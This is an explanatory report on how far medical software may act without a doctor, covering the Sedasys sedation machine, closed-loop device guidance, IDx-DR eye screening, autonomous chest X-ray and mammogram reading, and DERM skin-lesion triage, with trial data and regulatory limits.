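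Nobody has fully explained the lower mortality. The researchers suggested that patients had less heart damage from inappropriate shocks, according to *AHA*, Cardiovascular Business' report from the conference where they presented the trial. The American College of Cardiology raises the possibility that pacing, which doctors had thought fairly harmless, also does damage. Two years later, *Mortality reduction in relation to implantable cardioverter defibrillator* (2014) still described the cause as not fully evaluated.

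Professional advice changed anyway. In an editorial published with the trial, Bruce Wilkoff of the Cleveland Clinic urged doctors to stop favouring quick detection and treatment. In 2015 the Heart Rhythm Society and its partner societies abroad recommended that ICDs implanted as a precaution start treating at a rate between 185 and 200 beats a minute, and only after the rhythm had lasted at least 6 to 12 seconds, or 30 heartbeats. Patients who have already had a slower dangerous rhythm need a lower threshold, because a device set to 200 would not treat a tachycardia at 180.

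### How Sedasys controlled propofol

Propofol is a sedative that works quickly and wears off within minutes. The dose that makes a patient drowsy is close to the dose that stops her breathing, and there is no antidote, so the US label restricts its use to people trained in general anaesthesia. The Sedasys machine, made by the Johnson & Johnson company Ethicon Endo-Surgery, was meant to let a gastroenterologist and a nurse use propofol for a colonoscopy or an upper endoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera down the throat.

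The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2013) describes how the machine and the clinicians shared control. A clinician chose the infusion rate, up to a starting maximum, and the software calculated an initial dose from the patient's weight. The software could then lower or stop the infusion by itself, but only a clinician could raise it, and only once three minutes had passed since the last increase. The machine also tested whether the patient was awake by playing a request, vibrating a handset and waiting for the patient to squeeze it. If the patient responded slowly or not at all, the machine restricted further increases.

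| Reading | What the machine did by itself |
|---|---|
| Blood oxygen below 96% | Raised the oxygen supply to 8 litres a minute |
| Early signs of low oxygen or slow breathing | Paused propofol, then resumed at a lower rate once the reading recovered |
| Seriously low oxygen or no breathing | Stopped propofol until a clinician restarted it |
| Abnormal heart rate or blood pressure | Sounded an alarm but left the propofol unchanged |

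The low blood pressure in the last row may be a reflex reaction to the colonoscopy, so reducing the sedative may not be the right response. The software acted alone only when the reading clearly indicated too much propofol. Unlike an insulin pump, it could also fail safely, because a lightly sedated patient would wake up if the machine stopped.

Clinicians could bypass the limits that depended on the patient's condition by pressing a button for an extra dose, which was meant to treat brief discomfort. The only firm restriction was a 90-second wait between these doses. If the patient had low oxygen or had stopped breathing, the machine gave a warning but did not block the dose. In the main trial, clinicians gave at least one extra dose in 77% of colonoscopies, and these doses made up 27% of the propofol.

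### The evidence and the first refusal

Ethicon removed the anaesthesiologist from its studies in stages. In two studies with 96 patients in total, an anaesthesiologist first operated the machine, then watched a gastroenterologist and nurse operate it. The results were good enough for the main trial to go ahead without an anaesthesiologist.

In 2007, a trial randomly assigned 1,000 patients at eight US sites to Sedasys or to the usual sedation, a benzodiazepine and an opioid given by a nurse.

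| | Sedasys | Usual sedation |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 496 | 504 |
| Low oxygen during colonoscopy | 5% | 15% |
| Breathing stopped for over 30 seconds during colonoscopy | 35% | 33% |
| Average recovery time after colonoscopy | 2.7 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
| Doctors' satisfaction in colonoscopy, out of 100 | 92 | 76 |
| Sedation deeper than intended, all procedures | 12 patients (2.4%) | 5 patients (1.0%) |

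The trial's main measure combined how far and how long a patient's oxygen level fell. Sedasys did much better on it in colonoscopy, but in upper endoscopy the difference could have been due to chance. Patients stopped breathing about as often in both groups, so some of the benefit probably came from the extra oxygen the machine gave rather than from its control of the drug. No Sedasys patient had a serious adverse event.

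In May 2009 the FDA's advisers voted 8–2 for approval with conditions, but the agency refused in February 2010 because some patients had become too deeply sedated. There were only 17 such cases across both groups, so chance could explain the difference between them. But the FDA was concerned more broadly that the company wanted people without anaesthesia training to give a drug whose label required it. The company had not shown in a clinical study that its own training would teach them to rescue a patient who became too deeply sedated. Patients in both groups spent about the same number of minutes in deep sedation on average, but this did not address the FDA's concern.

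The company also disagreed with the FDA about the control group. According to *Johnson & Johnson and FDA Clash Over Rejection of Sedative* (Becker's ASC), the agency asked for data from patients sedated by anaesthesiologists, and the company replied that nobody had raised this before the FDA refused approval. The trial had compared propofol given by a machine with other drugs given by a nurse, so it could not show whether the machine was as safe as an anaesthesiologist giving propofol.

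The company appealed, but the FDA's *SEDASYS Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation System* (2011) records that the company withdrew the appeal in November 2011, about two weeks before an expert panel was due to hear it. By then the company could already sell the machine in Europe and Canada.

### Approval with an anaesthetist nearby

The FDA approved Sedasys in May 2013 for minimal to moderate sedation in adults who were healthy or had only mild disease, and only for the two endoscopic procedures. The advisers had narrowly favoured an upper age limit of 70, but the FDA and the company agreed to rely on general health instead. One team member, trained in propofol's effects on the heart and breathing, had to watch the patient and do nothing else. An anaesthesia professional also had to be on site and immediately available.

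The FDA also wrote down how the company could get rid of that last limit. It ordered two studies:

- The first would follow 866 patients and check that staff responded to every alarm that signalled low oxygen. A single confirmed failure to respond would keep the restriction in place.
- The second would follow 7,430 patients and count how often an anaesthesia professional had to rescue one. Two rescues would keep the restriction, and so would one if poor training had caused it.

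The second study was large enough to show with 99% confidence that such rescues happened in no more than one case in 1,000. Ethicon knew exactly what it had to prove, whereas Doctronic's original contract in Utah didn't specify what results would be good enough to remove the physician.

The FDA's *Post-Approval Studies (PAS) Database* lists both post-approval studies of the Sedasys sedation machine as terminated. Ethicon's *Sedasys Post Approval Study Users Response to System Alarms* shows that the first ended with 51 patients. Johnson & Johnson stopped selling the machine in March 2016, so nobody found out whether it needed an anaesthetist on site.

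### Why did Sedasys fail?

Sales of the Sedasys sedation machine were weak from the start, and Gizmodo Australia reported that four hospitals were using it by mid-2015. The machine doesn't seem to have failed because its dosing harmed patients. It had a serious recall in 2015, but ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS* attributes the recall to disinfectants that damaged the plastic of the control unit.

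One explanation for Sedasys's failure is that the limits on its use eliminated the savings. Engadget's *J&J's anesthesia-bot loses against its human counterparts* (2016) puts the cost of sedation at about $2,000 with an anaesthesia professional and $150 to $200 with the machine. A facility could save that money only by using fewer anaesthesia professionals, but it still needed one on site. A hospital might have had one covering several rooms, while a small clinic with none could not use Sedasys.

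Professional opposition also contributed to the machine's failure, although its effect is hard to separate from that of the limits. The American Society of Anesthesiologists had supported the 2010 refusal, and the company later accepted narrow terms. "The indication is very narrow, which is comforting to anesthesiologists," the machine's general manager said in the New Pittsburgh Courier's *Healthcare innovation threatens anesthesiologists* (2015). A US government review of failed innovations, the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Case study*, attributes the failure to a lack of demand and cites both the society's opposition and the small number of permitted procedures. The second explanation is doubtful by itself, since Americans have about 14 million colonoscopies a year.

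The third explanation is that doctors wanted deeper sedation than Sedasys could give. Before the US launch, Goudra, Singh and Chandrasekhara (2014) argued in *SEDASYS®, airway, oxygenation, and ventilation* that endoscopy often requires deep sedation and that the machine might even raise costs. Doctors in the trial liked Sedasys, but they were comparing it with a benzodiazepine and an opioid, not with the deep sedation an anaesthesiologist can provide.

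The first and third explanations fit together. The facilities with the most to save were already paying anaesthesia professionals, so their doctors were used to deeper sedation than the machine provided. Facilities where nurses gave the older drugs would have gained a better sedative, but they had no $2,000 fee to cut. The limits matched the safety evidence reasonably well, but they left few customers with a strong reason to buy. Johnson & Johnson was also restructuring its device business, according to *J&J drops Sedasys automated sedation system* (Becker's ASC), which would have made a slow seller easy to drop.

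### What should happen when the loop breaks?

The FDA later published *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), which gives general advice on closed-loop devices, including ventilators, anaesthesia machines and insulin pumps. Its recommendations are not binding.

The guidance emphasizes the fallback mode, the state a device enters when it detects a fault and stops automatic control. If a sensor comes loose, for example, the device might continue treatment at a fixed rate and alert the clinician. It should show why it switched, how much drug the patient has had, and how her vital signs have changed. When automatic control resumes, the device should prompt the clinician to enter any treatment given in the meantime, or it could exceed its dose limits without detecting it.

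A fallback that relies on a person works only if that person can respond in time. The FDA therefore asks companies to allow for the clinician's reaction time and training, and to verify that users can carry out the expected tasks. It had found Ethicon's first application weak on this point. The agency also warns that clinicians may trust the software too much (automation bias), lose track of the patient's condition, or lose skills they no longer practice.

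A device that works correctly can also hide a problem. Suppose a patient is bleeding internally and a machine keeps her blood pressure steady by giving more and more of a drug. The blood-pressure alarm stays silent because the pressure is normal, so the rising dose may be the only sign that she is getting worse. The FDA recommends showing the current and past doses, with alarms where necessary, and warning users when delivery has stayed at its maximum for longer than expected.

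The guidance also recommends dose limits similar to Control-IQ's and a log like the one the FDA requires of insulin-dosing software, with clinicians' interventions recorded too.

### Closed-loop anaesthesia today

Closed-loop anaesthesia has advanced furthest where the software's task is narrowest. In 2022 the FDA approved GE HealthCare's End-tidal Control, which adjusts the supply of anaesthetic gas to keep its concentration in the patient's breath at a target. The anaesthetist chooses the target and remains in the room, so a person still decides how deeply the patient should sleep.

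Other systems, still mainly research tools in 2025, adjust propofol according to the brain's electrical activity. They face a harder measurement problem, because brain signals give only an indirect estimate of how deeply someone is anaesthetised. The FDA notes in its guidance that other drugs, movement and electrical surgical tools can distort the reading. Stopping the drug is not a safe fallback, since the patient could wake during surgery.

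## When may software read a medical image with no doctor looking?

Software that wrongly reports a scan as normal usually has no chance to correct the error, because the scan may never be looked at again. An insulin pump, by contrast, can start to correct a bad dose five minutes later, when the next glucose reading arrives.

Two products handle this risk in opposite ways. IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, checks photographs of the eyes of people with diabetes and gives nearly every patient a result. ChestLink reports only the chest X-rays it rates as normal with high confidence and leaves the rest to radiologists.

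### An eye exam in the family doctor's clinic

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. More than 24,000 Americans lose some or all of their sight to this damage, called diabetic retinopathy, each year. Treatment works best before the patient notices anything wrong, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have the recommended eye exams. With IDx-DR, they can have the exam at a clinic they already visit.

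The FDA authorised the IDx-DR software in April 2018 with narrow indications for use, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces. The patient must be an adult with diabetes who has not previously been diagnosed with retinopathy. The software may check only for "more than mild" retinopathy, which includes swelling at the centre of the retina, and may use pictures from only one model of camera. The labelling also restricts it to people without visual symptoms, since someone with blurred vision needs an eye doctor whatever the software finds.

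A clinic staff member takes two photographs of each eye. One algorithm checks whether the photographs are sharp, well lit and aimed at the right part of the retina. If they are not, the staff member gets up to three attempts, then widens the pupils with eye drops and gets three more. A second algorithm looks for signs of disease, such as bleeding and tiny bulges in the blood vessels, and combines them into a single result.

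| Output | What should happen next |
|---|---|
| More than mild retinopathy detected | Referral to an eye specialist |
| More than mild retinopathy not detected | Another test at a suitable later date |
| Insufficient image quality | Immediate retest or referral to an eye specialist |

The third output is an escalation rule. It matters because a medical problem, such as a cataract or bleeding, can make an eye hard to photograph. In the main trial, 33 patients got this output, and ten of them had more than mild retinopathy. The software would have missed all ten if it had treated unreadable pictures as negative results.

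### The trial of 900 patients

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested IDx-DR at ten US primary care sites. The operators had never photographed an eye before and received four hours of training. After each exam, a professional photographer took wider, three-dimensional pictures and a scan of the retina's thickness, and expert readers graded them without seeing the software's result. IDx, which made the software, paid for the study, but an outside firm locked the program beforehand and kept IDx away from it until the end.

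Of the 900 people who enrolled, 819 had both a result from the software and a grade from the experts.

| | More than mild retinopathy | Mild or none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| Not detected | 25 | 556 | 581 |
| Total | 198 | 621 | 819 |

The researchers had discussed targets of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity with the FDA in advance. After a planned statistical adjustment, the software's sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity was 90.7%. The specificity result is solid, but the sensitivity result is less so because its confidence interval runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below the target. The formal test only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75%.

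The software did better on the dangerous cases, detecting 37 of the 38 patients whose photographs showed a threat to their sight and all 16 with the most advanced form of retinopathy. In earlier studies that used the same grading scale, ophthalmologists who examined patients directly caught 33%, 34% and 73% of cases. The comparison is rough because the patients were different, but it suggests that the software's 87% is respectable.

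Almost the same software had reached 97% sensitivity in the laboratory. Abràmoff and colleagues think sensitivity fell in the clinics because novices took the pictures, the experts had better images to judge by, and the patients were less selected. Anyone who had set the limits from the laboratory figure would have expected the software to miss 3% of cases, but in the clinics it missed about 13%.

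### Why a positive result leads only to a referral

More than a quarter of the positive results were wrong (65 of 238). That error rate would be intolerable if the software could order laser treatment, but a positive result only sends the patient to an eye specialist, who makes a fresh diagnosis before treating anything. People with diabetes should see an eye specialist every year anyway, so the FDA concluded that a false alarm carried no significant risk.

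The FDA worried more about missed disease. About one in 23 people the software cleared had more than mild retinopathy. The FDA accepted this because the disease progresses slowly, so a later screening may catch it, and because patients are still advised to see their eye specialist as usual. That advice is a weak safeguard for the people IDx-DR is meant to reach, since many of them don't see an eye specialist.

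A patient who gets a clear result may also conclude that her eyes are fine, even though the label warns that the software does not look for glaucoma or macular degeneration, which can both cause blindness. In the trial, the software did not flag six of the 11 people who had an enlarged optic disc cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and it cleared 13 of the 26 people with signs that can indicate macular degeneration. The trial was too small to measure how well the software performs on these diseases.

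The FDA also made the company write a protocol stating how large a change to the software would require a new submission. Doctronic's contract in Utah had nothing similar. Naming the camera also limits how the software can be used. When the makers wanted to use a cheaper handheld camera that takes one picture of each eye, they ran another trial at eight clinics, described in *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*.

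### The eye software in use

The quality check can cause problems outside a trial. Beede and colleagues (2020) watched nurses use a Google eye-screening system in 11 clinics in Thailand, some of which had no room dark enough for good photographs. The system rejected 21% of the 1,838 images it received in the first six months. Patients with rejected images were told to see a specialist at another hospital, which could mean a long journey for someone with healthy eyes.

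In the IDx-DR trial, only 4% of patients had no usable result. That figure counts patients after all retries rather than single images, so the gap between the two systems is smaller than it looks. Even in the trial, about 35% of patients needed more than one attempt and 24% needed eye drops. A strict quality limit protects the software's accuracy, but clinics need time, eye drops and a dark room to meet it.

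The best evidence of benefit comes from ACCESS, a randomised trial that Wolf and colleagues published in 2024. They offered young people with diabetes an autonomous eye exam during an ordinary clinic visit. The completion rate rose to 100%, according to *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*. It was 22% in the control group, which was referred to an eye specialist in the usual way. Some of that gap comes from the trial's design, because the patients offered the autonomous exam were already at the clinic. Only 64% of those with an abnormal result went on to see a specialist, so about a third of the referrals brought no benefit. The participants were aged 8 to 21, below the minimum age of 22 in the FDA's indications.

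Uptake is harder to judge. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* cites the manufacturer's figure of more than 1,000 US clinics with the system, but that doesn't measure how many patients they examine with it.

### Closing only the normal X-rays

Many of IDx-DR's patients would otherwise get no exam, so even imperfect software can find disease that would have been missed. In European hospitals, a radiologist normally reads each chest X-ray. Software that takes over some of those X-rays saves time but may miss something the radiologist would have seen, so its makers have to set a much stricter threshold.

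ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification in 2022 as the first product to report X-rays by itself. The company claimed that ChestLink would automate 15% to 40% of daily reporting, depending on the institution (Fischer 2022, *Oxipit scores CE Mark for first autonomous AI application, ChestLink*).

In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Radiology, 2023), Plesner, Müller and colleagues tested ChestLink on 1,529 films from four Danish hospitals. Three chest radiologists judged 1,100 of the films abnormal, and ChestLink passed 1,090 of those to a human, a sensitivity of 99.1%. The original hospital reports had identified 72.3% of the abnormal films. ChestLink missed one film with a critical finding, which Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports* describes as a subtle sign of pneumonia.

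Because of this caution, ChestLink closed only 120 of the 429 normal films, or 7.8% of all films in the study. That share is about half the low end of Oxipit's range. Among outpatients, who are healthier, it was 11.6%.

Despite its far higher sensitivity, ChestLink also had a lower negative predictive value than IDx-DR, because 72% of the Danish films were abnormal, compared with 24% of the patients in the eye trial. Of the 130 films ChestLink closed, ten, or one in 13, were abnormal. Most of the ten showed nothing urgent, but a hospital that looked only at negative predictive value would have wrongly ranked IDx-DR above ChestLink.

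### Moving the threshold

Most X-ray software is built to find disease, and its standard setting is wrong for identifying normal films. *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload* evaluated a product that scores each film from 0 to 100 for ten abnormalities. The product had no measure of normality, so the researchers had to derive one from those scores.

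In *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting*, Plesner, Müller and colleagues did something similar in 2024 with a different product, which looks for 85 kinds of finding. The highest of the 85 scores became the film's overall score, and the software would close a film only if that score fell below a cut-off, which the researchers chose using 1,961 films that radiologists had already labelled. With a lower cut-off, the software closes fewer abnormal films, but also fewer normal ones.

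They reported three settings. The numbers of missed films below follow from the sensitivities, rounded to whole films.

| Sensitivity | Normal films closed (of 730) | Abnormal films closed by mistake (of 1,231) | Share of all films closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 179 | 1 | 9% |
| 99.0% | 344 | 12 | 18% |
| 98.0% | 385 | 25 | 21% |

Loosening the setting from 99.9% to 99.0% lets the software close 165 more normal films but makes it miss 11 more abnormal ones, so the hospital saves 15 readings for each extra miss. At 98.0%, the software closes only 41 more normal films and misses another 13 abnormal ones, which saves about three readings per extra miss. A hospital might reasonably argue about the first step, but the second saves too few readings to justify the extra misses, even though 98% and 99% sound almost the same.

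What the software misses also matters. *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), a release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a tumour in a 67-year-old woman that resembled a harmless thickening of the lung's lining. The software missed it at the 98.0% setting but not at the stricter ones. The radiologist had reported it and sent her for a CT scan.

Requiring software to be as sensitive as radiologists is not enough if its errors are worse. Plesner and colleagues set software to a sensitivity of 87.2%, matching the hospital's own reports. The software and the radiologists then missed the same number of films, but 27 of the software's misses were critical, compared with 14 of the radiologists'. Plesner attributes this to radiologists interpreting an X-ray in light of the patient's illness, which the software does not do. The software had to reach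 a sensitivity of about 95% before its critical misses were as rare as the radiologists'.

### Results from larger groups

The Danish studies tested old films, and the researchers fitted the three cut-offs to the same films they reported on, so performance at another hospital could easily be worse. In *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026) ran a silent trial of a commercial product for a year at five UK National Health Service (NHS) hospital sites. The software processed every film, but nobody acted on its output. *Large-Scale Study on AI’s Impact on Identifying Chest Radiographs* tested another product on outpatients and counted a film as normal if it showed no disease that needed action.

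| | Danish hospitals (2023) | NHS hospitals | Outpatients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 1,529 | 63,083 | 14,057 |
| Share that were normal | 28% | About 53% | 71% |
| Sensitivity | 99.1% | 97% | 98.9% |
| Share of normal films closed | 28% | 35% | 29% |
| Normal films closed, as a share of all films | 7.8% | 18.5% | 20.6% |

The software closed roughly the same share of normal films everywhere, so the saving grew mainly because there were more normal films to close. Limiting such software to outpatients or routine check-ups therefore makes it safer and more useful. An early customer, a clinic in Kaunas, did roughly that. It uses ChestLink for preventive health checks of employees and drivers, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract*.

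The NHS trial also shows that a miss rate depends heavily on which films are counted. The software labelled 12,422 films as normal. Radiologists had reported roughly 750 of these as abnormal, but 412 of the disagreements came from a program that had misread the written reports. Experts reviewed the rest and judged 31 to be clinically significant misses. Storey and colleagues give the rate as 0.05% of all films. The rate is 0.25%, or one in 400, among the films the software would have closed, which are the only ones where it could have missed an abnormality.

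Even that may be too low, because the experts reviewed only disagreements. A film that the software and the radiologist both got wrong was counted as a correct closure.

### The case against autonomous reading

Radiologists' organisations have opposed or slowed this use of software for years. In 2020 the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America told the FDA that it was too early to authorise autonomous reading, and asked for more rigorous testing and continued surveillance. In February 2026 the UK's Royal College of Radiologists and other professional bodies called for clear accountability and for clinicians to lead the adoption of AI, according to Digital Health's *Clinicians must lead on AI in healthcare, say medical bodies* (2026).

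Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, support cautious adoption but set out the objections in more detail. One is that "normal" has no agreed definition. An X-ray that is unremarkable for an 80-year-old with chronic lung disease would be alarming in a healthy 20-year-old. The two Danish studies used different definitions, and a looser one lets the software report more X-rays without a doctor. Nash and colleagues want professional bodies or regulators to fix the definition before any hospital starts autonomous reporting, and software makers to disclose the one they used.

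A patient may also need more tests after a normal X-ray. For example, a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan, and a radiologist who reads the request form can recommend one. The doctor who ordered the X-ray also knows about the smoking and, under the proposed workflow, could ask a radiologist to look at the image. That helps only if the doctor still has doubts after reading "normal" on the report.

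Mistakes are also hard to find, because hospitals usually discover errors in X-ray reports when a second radiologist disagrees with the first, which can't happen if nobody checks the report. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the closed films. This is a sound idea, but it would catch few misses. In the NHS trial, one closed film in 400 had a significant miss, so a 5% sample of that year's closed films would have turned up one or two.

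If software read the normal films, radiologists would see mostly abnormal ones, which is more tiring, and they might lose their sense of what normal looks like. Trainees would have fewer chances to develop that sense. Hospitals could mix some normal films back in, but this would give up some of the time saved.

The main reply to these objections is that the present system is not very safe either. Nash and colleagues report that the UK has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs and that about 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report, during which a tumour on one of them would also go unnoticed. Supporters can also cite the 72.3% sensitivity of the Danish hospital reports, although comparing the software with that figure makes it look better than it should. A radiologist may leave out an old scar because it has no bearing on why the patient came in, and the reports' sensitivity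 for critical findings was 93.5%.

Few patients support autonomous AI so far. In a survey that Nash and colleagues cite, 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% endorsed autonomous AI. Responsibility for the software's errors is also unsettled, though the maker of IDx-DR accepts liability by contract.

### What is authorised in 2026

The table lists the main products that may act without a doctor reading the image. It omits software that assesses skin lesions.

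| | US | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic eye disease | LumineticsCore (2018), EyeArt (2020), AEYE-DS (2022) | EyeArt | Automated grading in Scotland's screening programme |
| Normal chest X-rays | No product announced | ChestLink (2022) | Not permitted |
| Normal screening mammograms | No product announced | Vara (2026) | Not permitted |

The American eye products have similar limits. AEYE-DS, for example, was first cleared for the same group of patients and the same camera as IDx-DR. For X-rays, US companies are pursuing software that drafts a report for a radiologist to approve, which is decision support. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) reports that the FDA gave Aidoc's product "breakthrough" status in June 2026. Harrison.ai's product received the same status in November. The status speeds up the FDA's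 review but does not allow a company to sell the product.

UK radiation law requires a named human operator to sign the report for every X-ray, so Nash and colleagues conclude that autonomous reporting is illegal. Oxipit (2025) argues that the rules allow automatic reports if a radiologist can sign them off and the hospital has a strong quality check. But if the radiologist signs before the report is issued, the radiologist is making the decision. Photographs of the retina involve no such radiation, and Scotland has let software close cases with normal photographs since the early 2010s. The government agreed in October 2026 to adopt all 44 recommendations of a national commission on AI in healthcare, according to Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026), but the radiation rules still apply until they are amended.

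The newest European product, from the Berlin company Vara, received certification in September 2026 to report clearly normal mammograms with no radiologist. At least one radiologist still reads each of the others. European screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, and about 97% turn out normal. The software may work without a radiologist only in organised screening, not for women with symptoms. VI Partners' *Vara receives world-first CE certification for autonomous AI in breast cancer screening* (2026) describes a second system that monitors each site's equipment and daily results, and returns the site to full human reading if they drift outside set limits.

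The evidence for Vara is less direct than the evidence for IDx-DR or ChestLink. As The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out, the company's main study, with 463,094 women, tested software that helped radiologists, who chose when to use it. The radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it. That is a good result for decision support, but it doesn't show how many cancers the software would miss among the mammograms it clears alone.

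## Can software decide who needs to see a doctor, and how soon?

Triage software decides whether someone needs to see a doctor and how long they can wait. Its most dangerous mistake is under-triage, which means sending an ill person home or putting them in too slow a queue. These mistakes are hard to find, because a person told that nothing is wrong has little reason to come back. Over-triage is the opposite mistake, giving urgent care to people who don't need it.

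Over-triage can also hurt people who are ill. UK dermatologists receive about 1.2 million referrals a year, according to *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), guidance from NICE, which advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies to use. About 60% are urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer, and only 6% of those turn out to be cancer. Meanwhile, about a quarter of melanomas, which cause most skin cancer deaths, are found through routine referrals or follow-up appointments, according to *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023). Hospitals often cancel routine clinics to make room for urgent patients, so a harmless mole in the urgent queue can delay the diagnosis of a melanoma in the routine one.

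### How DERM triages a suspicious mole

DERM, made by the London company Skin Analytics, takes harmless skin lesions out of the urgent queue. A GP who suspects skin cancer refers the patient to a photography clinic, where trained staff photograph the lesion with a smartphone and a magnifying lens. DERM labels the lesion as one of three cancers, one of several conditions that can precede or resemble cancer, or benign. If a lesion has features of more than one type, DERM gives it the most serious label, even when a harmless one is more likely.

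If every lesion is benign, the hospital can discharge the patient from the urgent pathway. These patients get a letter and no further appointment, according to Chelsea and Westminster Hospital NHS Foundation Trust's patient leaflet *Teledermatology rapid access clinic*. In all other cases, a hospital dermatologist looks at the photographs and decides what to do.

Skin Analytics set sensitivity targets for its software in advance. It was meant to detect at least 95% of melanomas and squamous cell carcinomas, and at least 90% of two precancerous conditions and of basal cell carcinomas, which are common but rarely spread. Thomas and colleagues, some of whom work for the company, followed two versions of the software at hospitals in Birmingham and West Suffolk. In Birmingham, the newer version cleared 73% of benign lesions, compared with 49% for the older one, and labelled none of the 180 cancers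 benign.

### What DERM may not assess

DERM's scope limits mostly describe what the camera can't capture well. The software may not assess:

- patients under 18, or patients with more than three suspicious lesions
- lesions too large for the lens, open or ulcerated
- lesions under hair, tattoos or scars
- lesions under a nail, on the genitals, palms or soles, or on moist surfaces such as the inside of the mouth
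- lesions that a doctor has already biopsied

About a quarter of lesions on the urgent pathway fall outside these limits, according to company data that NICE cites. These lesions go to a dermatologist, so the limits make the software less useful but do not leave anyone without care.

Clinic staff have to apply most of the limits, and they make mistakes. Thomas and colleagues describe two melanomas that DERM labelled benign. Both were beneath normal-looking skin, and a review later found that staff should not have submitted either one. Staff also took a few photographs with a lens that the company had not approved.

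### Dropping the dermatologist's review

At first, a dermatologist working for Skin Analytics checked every case that DERM marked for discharge. The law did not require this "second read". If the reviewer disagreed, the case went to a hospital dermatologist.

Three evaluations report what the reviewers found. Thomas and colleagues give results for each version of the software. NIHR ARC KSS's *Evaluation of Deep Ensemble for the Recognition of Malignancy (DERM)*, commissioned by the health department, covers four sites. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) covers the first three months at an NHS hospital trust in North West England.

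| Where | Discharges reviewed | Overturned by the reviewer | Cancers found among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birmingham, older version | 1,393 | 502 (36%) | 11 |
| West Suffolk, older version | 168 | 81 (48%) | 1 |
| Birmingham, newer version | 1,486 | 588 (40%) | 0 |
| West Suffolk, newer version | 297 | 146 (49%) | 0 |
| Four sites, health department | About 2,100 | 754 (36%) | 7 |
| North West England | 311 | 80 (26%) | 4 |

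Altogether, the reviewers overturned about 2,150 discharges and found 23 cancers, about one for every 94 patients they kept in the queue. Most of the seven cancers found in the health department's evaluation were low-risk basal cell carcinomas, as were three of the four found in North West England.

These results make concordance hard to use as a pass mark. The reviewers agreed with only 51% to 74% of DERM's discharges, far below the 98% that Utah requires of Legion's renewal software. Few of the disagreements involved a missed cancer, but the reviewers weren't necessarily wrong about the rest. Hospital dermatologists discharged only 11% to 41% of the patients whose discharges the reviewers had overturned, according to Thomas and colleagues and the health department's evaluation.

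The second read also kept many more patients in the queue. In a case study of Chelsea and Westminster Hospital, Skin Analytics reported that DERM and the reviewers together discharged 21% of patients, and that the share could reach 38% without the second read. The hospital has since dropped the second read. Chelsea and Westminster Hospital NHS Foundation Trust's *Trust expands use of regulated AI to safely speed up patient access* puts the saving at more than 35% of dermatologist appointments. The trust extended autonomous use to a second hospital in 2025.

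Other trusts do not have to meet a numerical standard before they do the same. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* advises them to consider starting with a second read and says they can move to autonomous use "once there is local confidence in implementation practices". Two trusts with identical results could therefore make opposite decisions. Earnshaw and colleagues think removing the review may be premature, because patients with the four cancers in their study would have been sent home without it. Staff interviewed for the health department's evaluation found the review reassuring, and some did not want to lose it yet.

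### How many cancers does a 99.8% figure leave?

Skin Analytics and the NHS usually describe DERM's safety by its negative predictive value, the percentage of negative results that are correct. A value of 99.8% means 20 missed cases per 10,000 negative results.

The 99.8% comes from NHS England's *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection* (2024), a white paper by the consultancy Edge Health. The table compares it with other published figures, which are based on different definitions of a miss.

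| Source of the figure | What counts as a miss | Negative predictive value | Misses per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing everyone without looking | Melanoma | 97.5% | 250 |
| Dermatologists, face to face | Melanoma | 98.9% | 110 |
| White paper's proposed standard | Melanoma | 99% | 100 |
| DERM, white paper | Melanoma | 99.8% | 20 |
| DERM, white paper | Melanoma or squamous cell carcinoma | 99.6% | 40 |
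| DERM, company monitoring in 2026 | Any skin cancer | 99.5% | 50 |
| DERM, Birmingham, newer version | Cancer, precancer or atypical mole | 93.2% | 680 |

Only 2.5% of the lesions in the white paper were melanomas, so even the first row scores 97.5%, and the proposed standard of 99% is not very strict. The dermatologists' figure is also uncertain. It combines two studies with 1,714 lesions, and in the larger one the dermatologists missed 11 of 41 melanomas.

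None of the lesions in the last row was a cancer, and many precancerous patches never become one. But if a trust wants DERM to catch precancers, about one in 15 of the lesions DERM cleared should have gone to a dermatologist.

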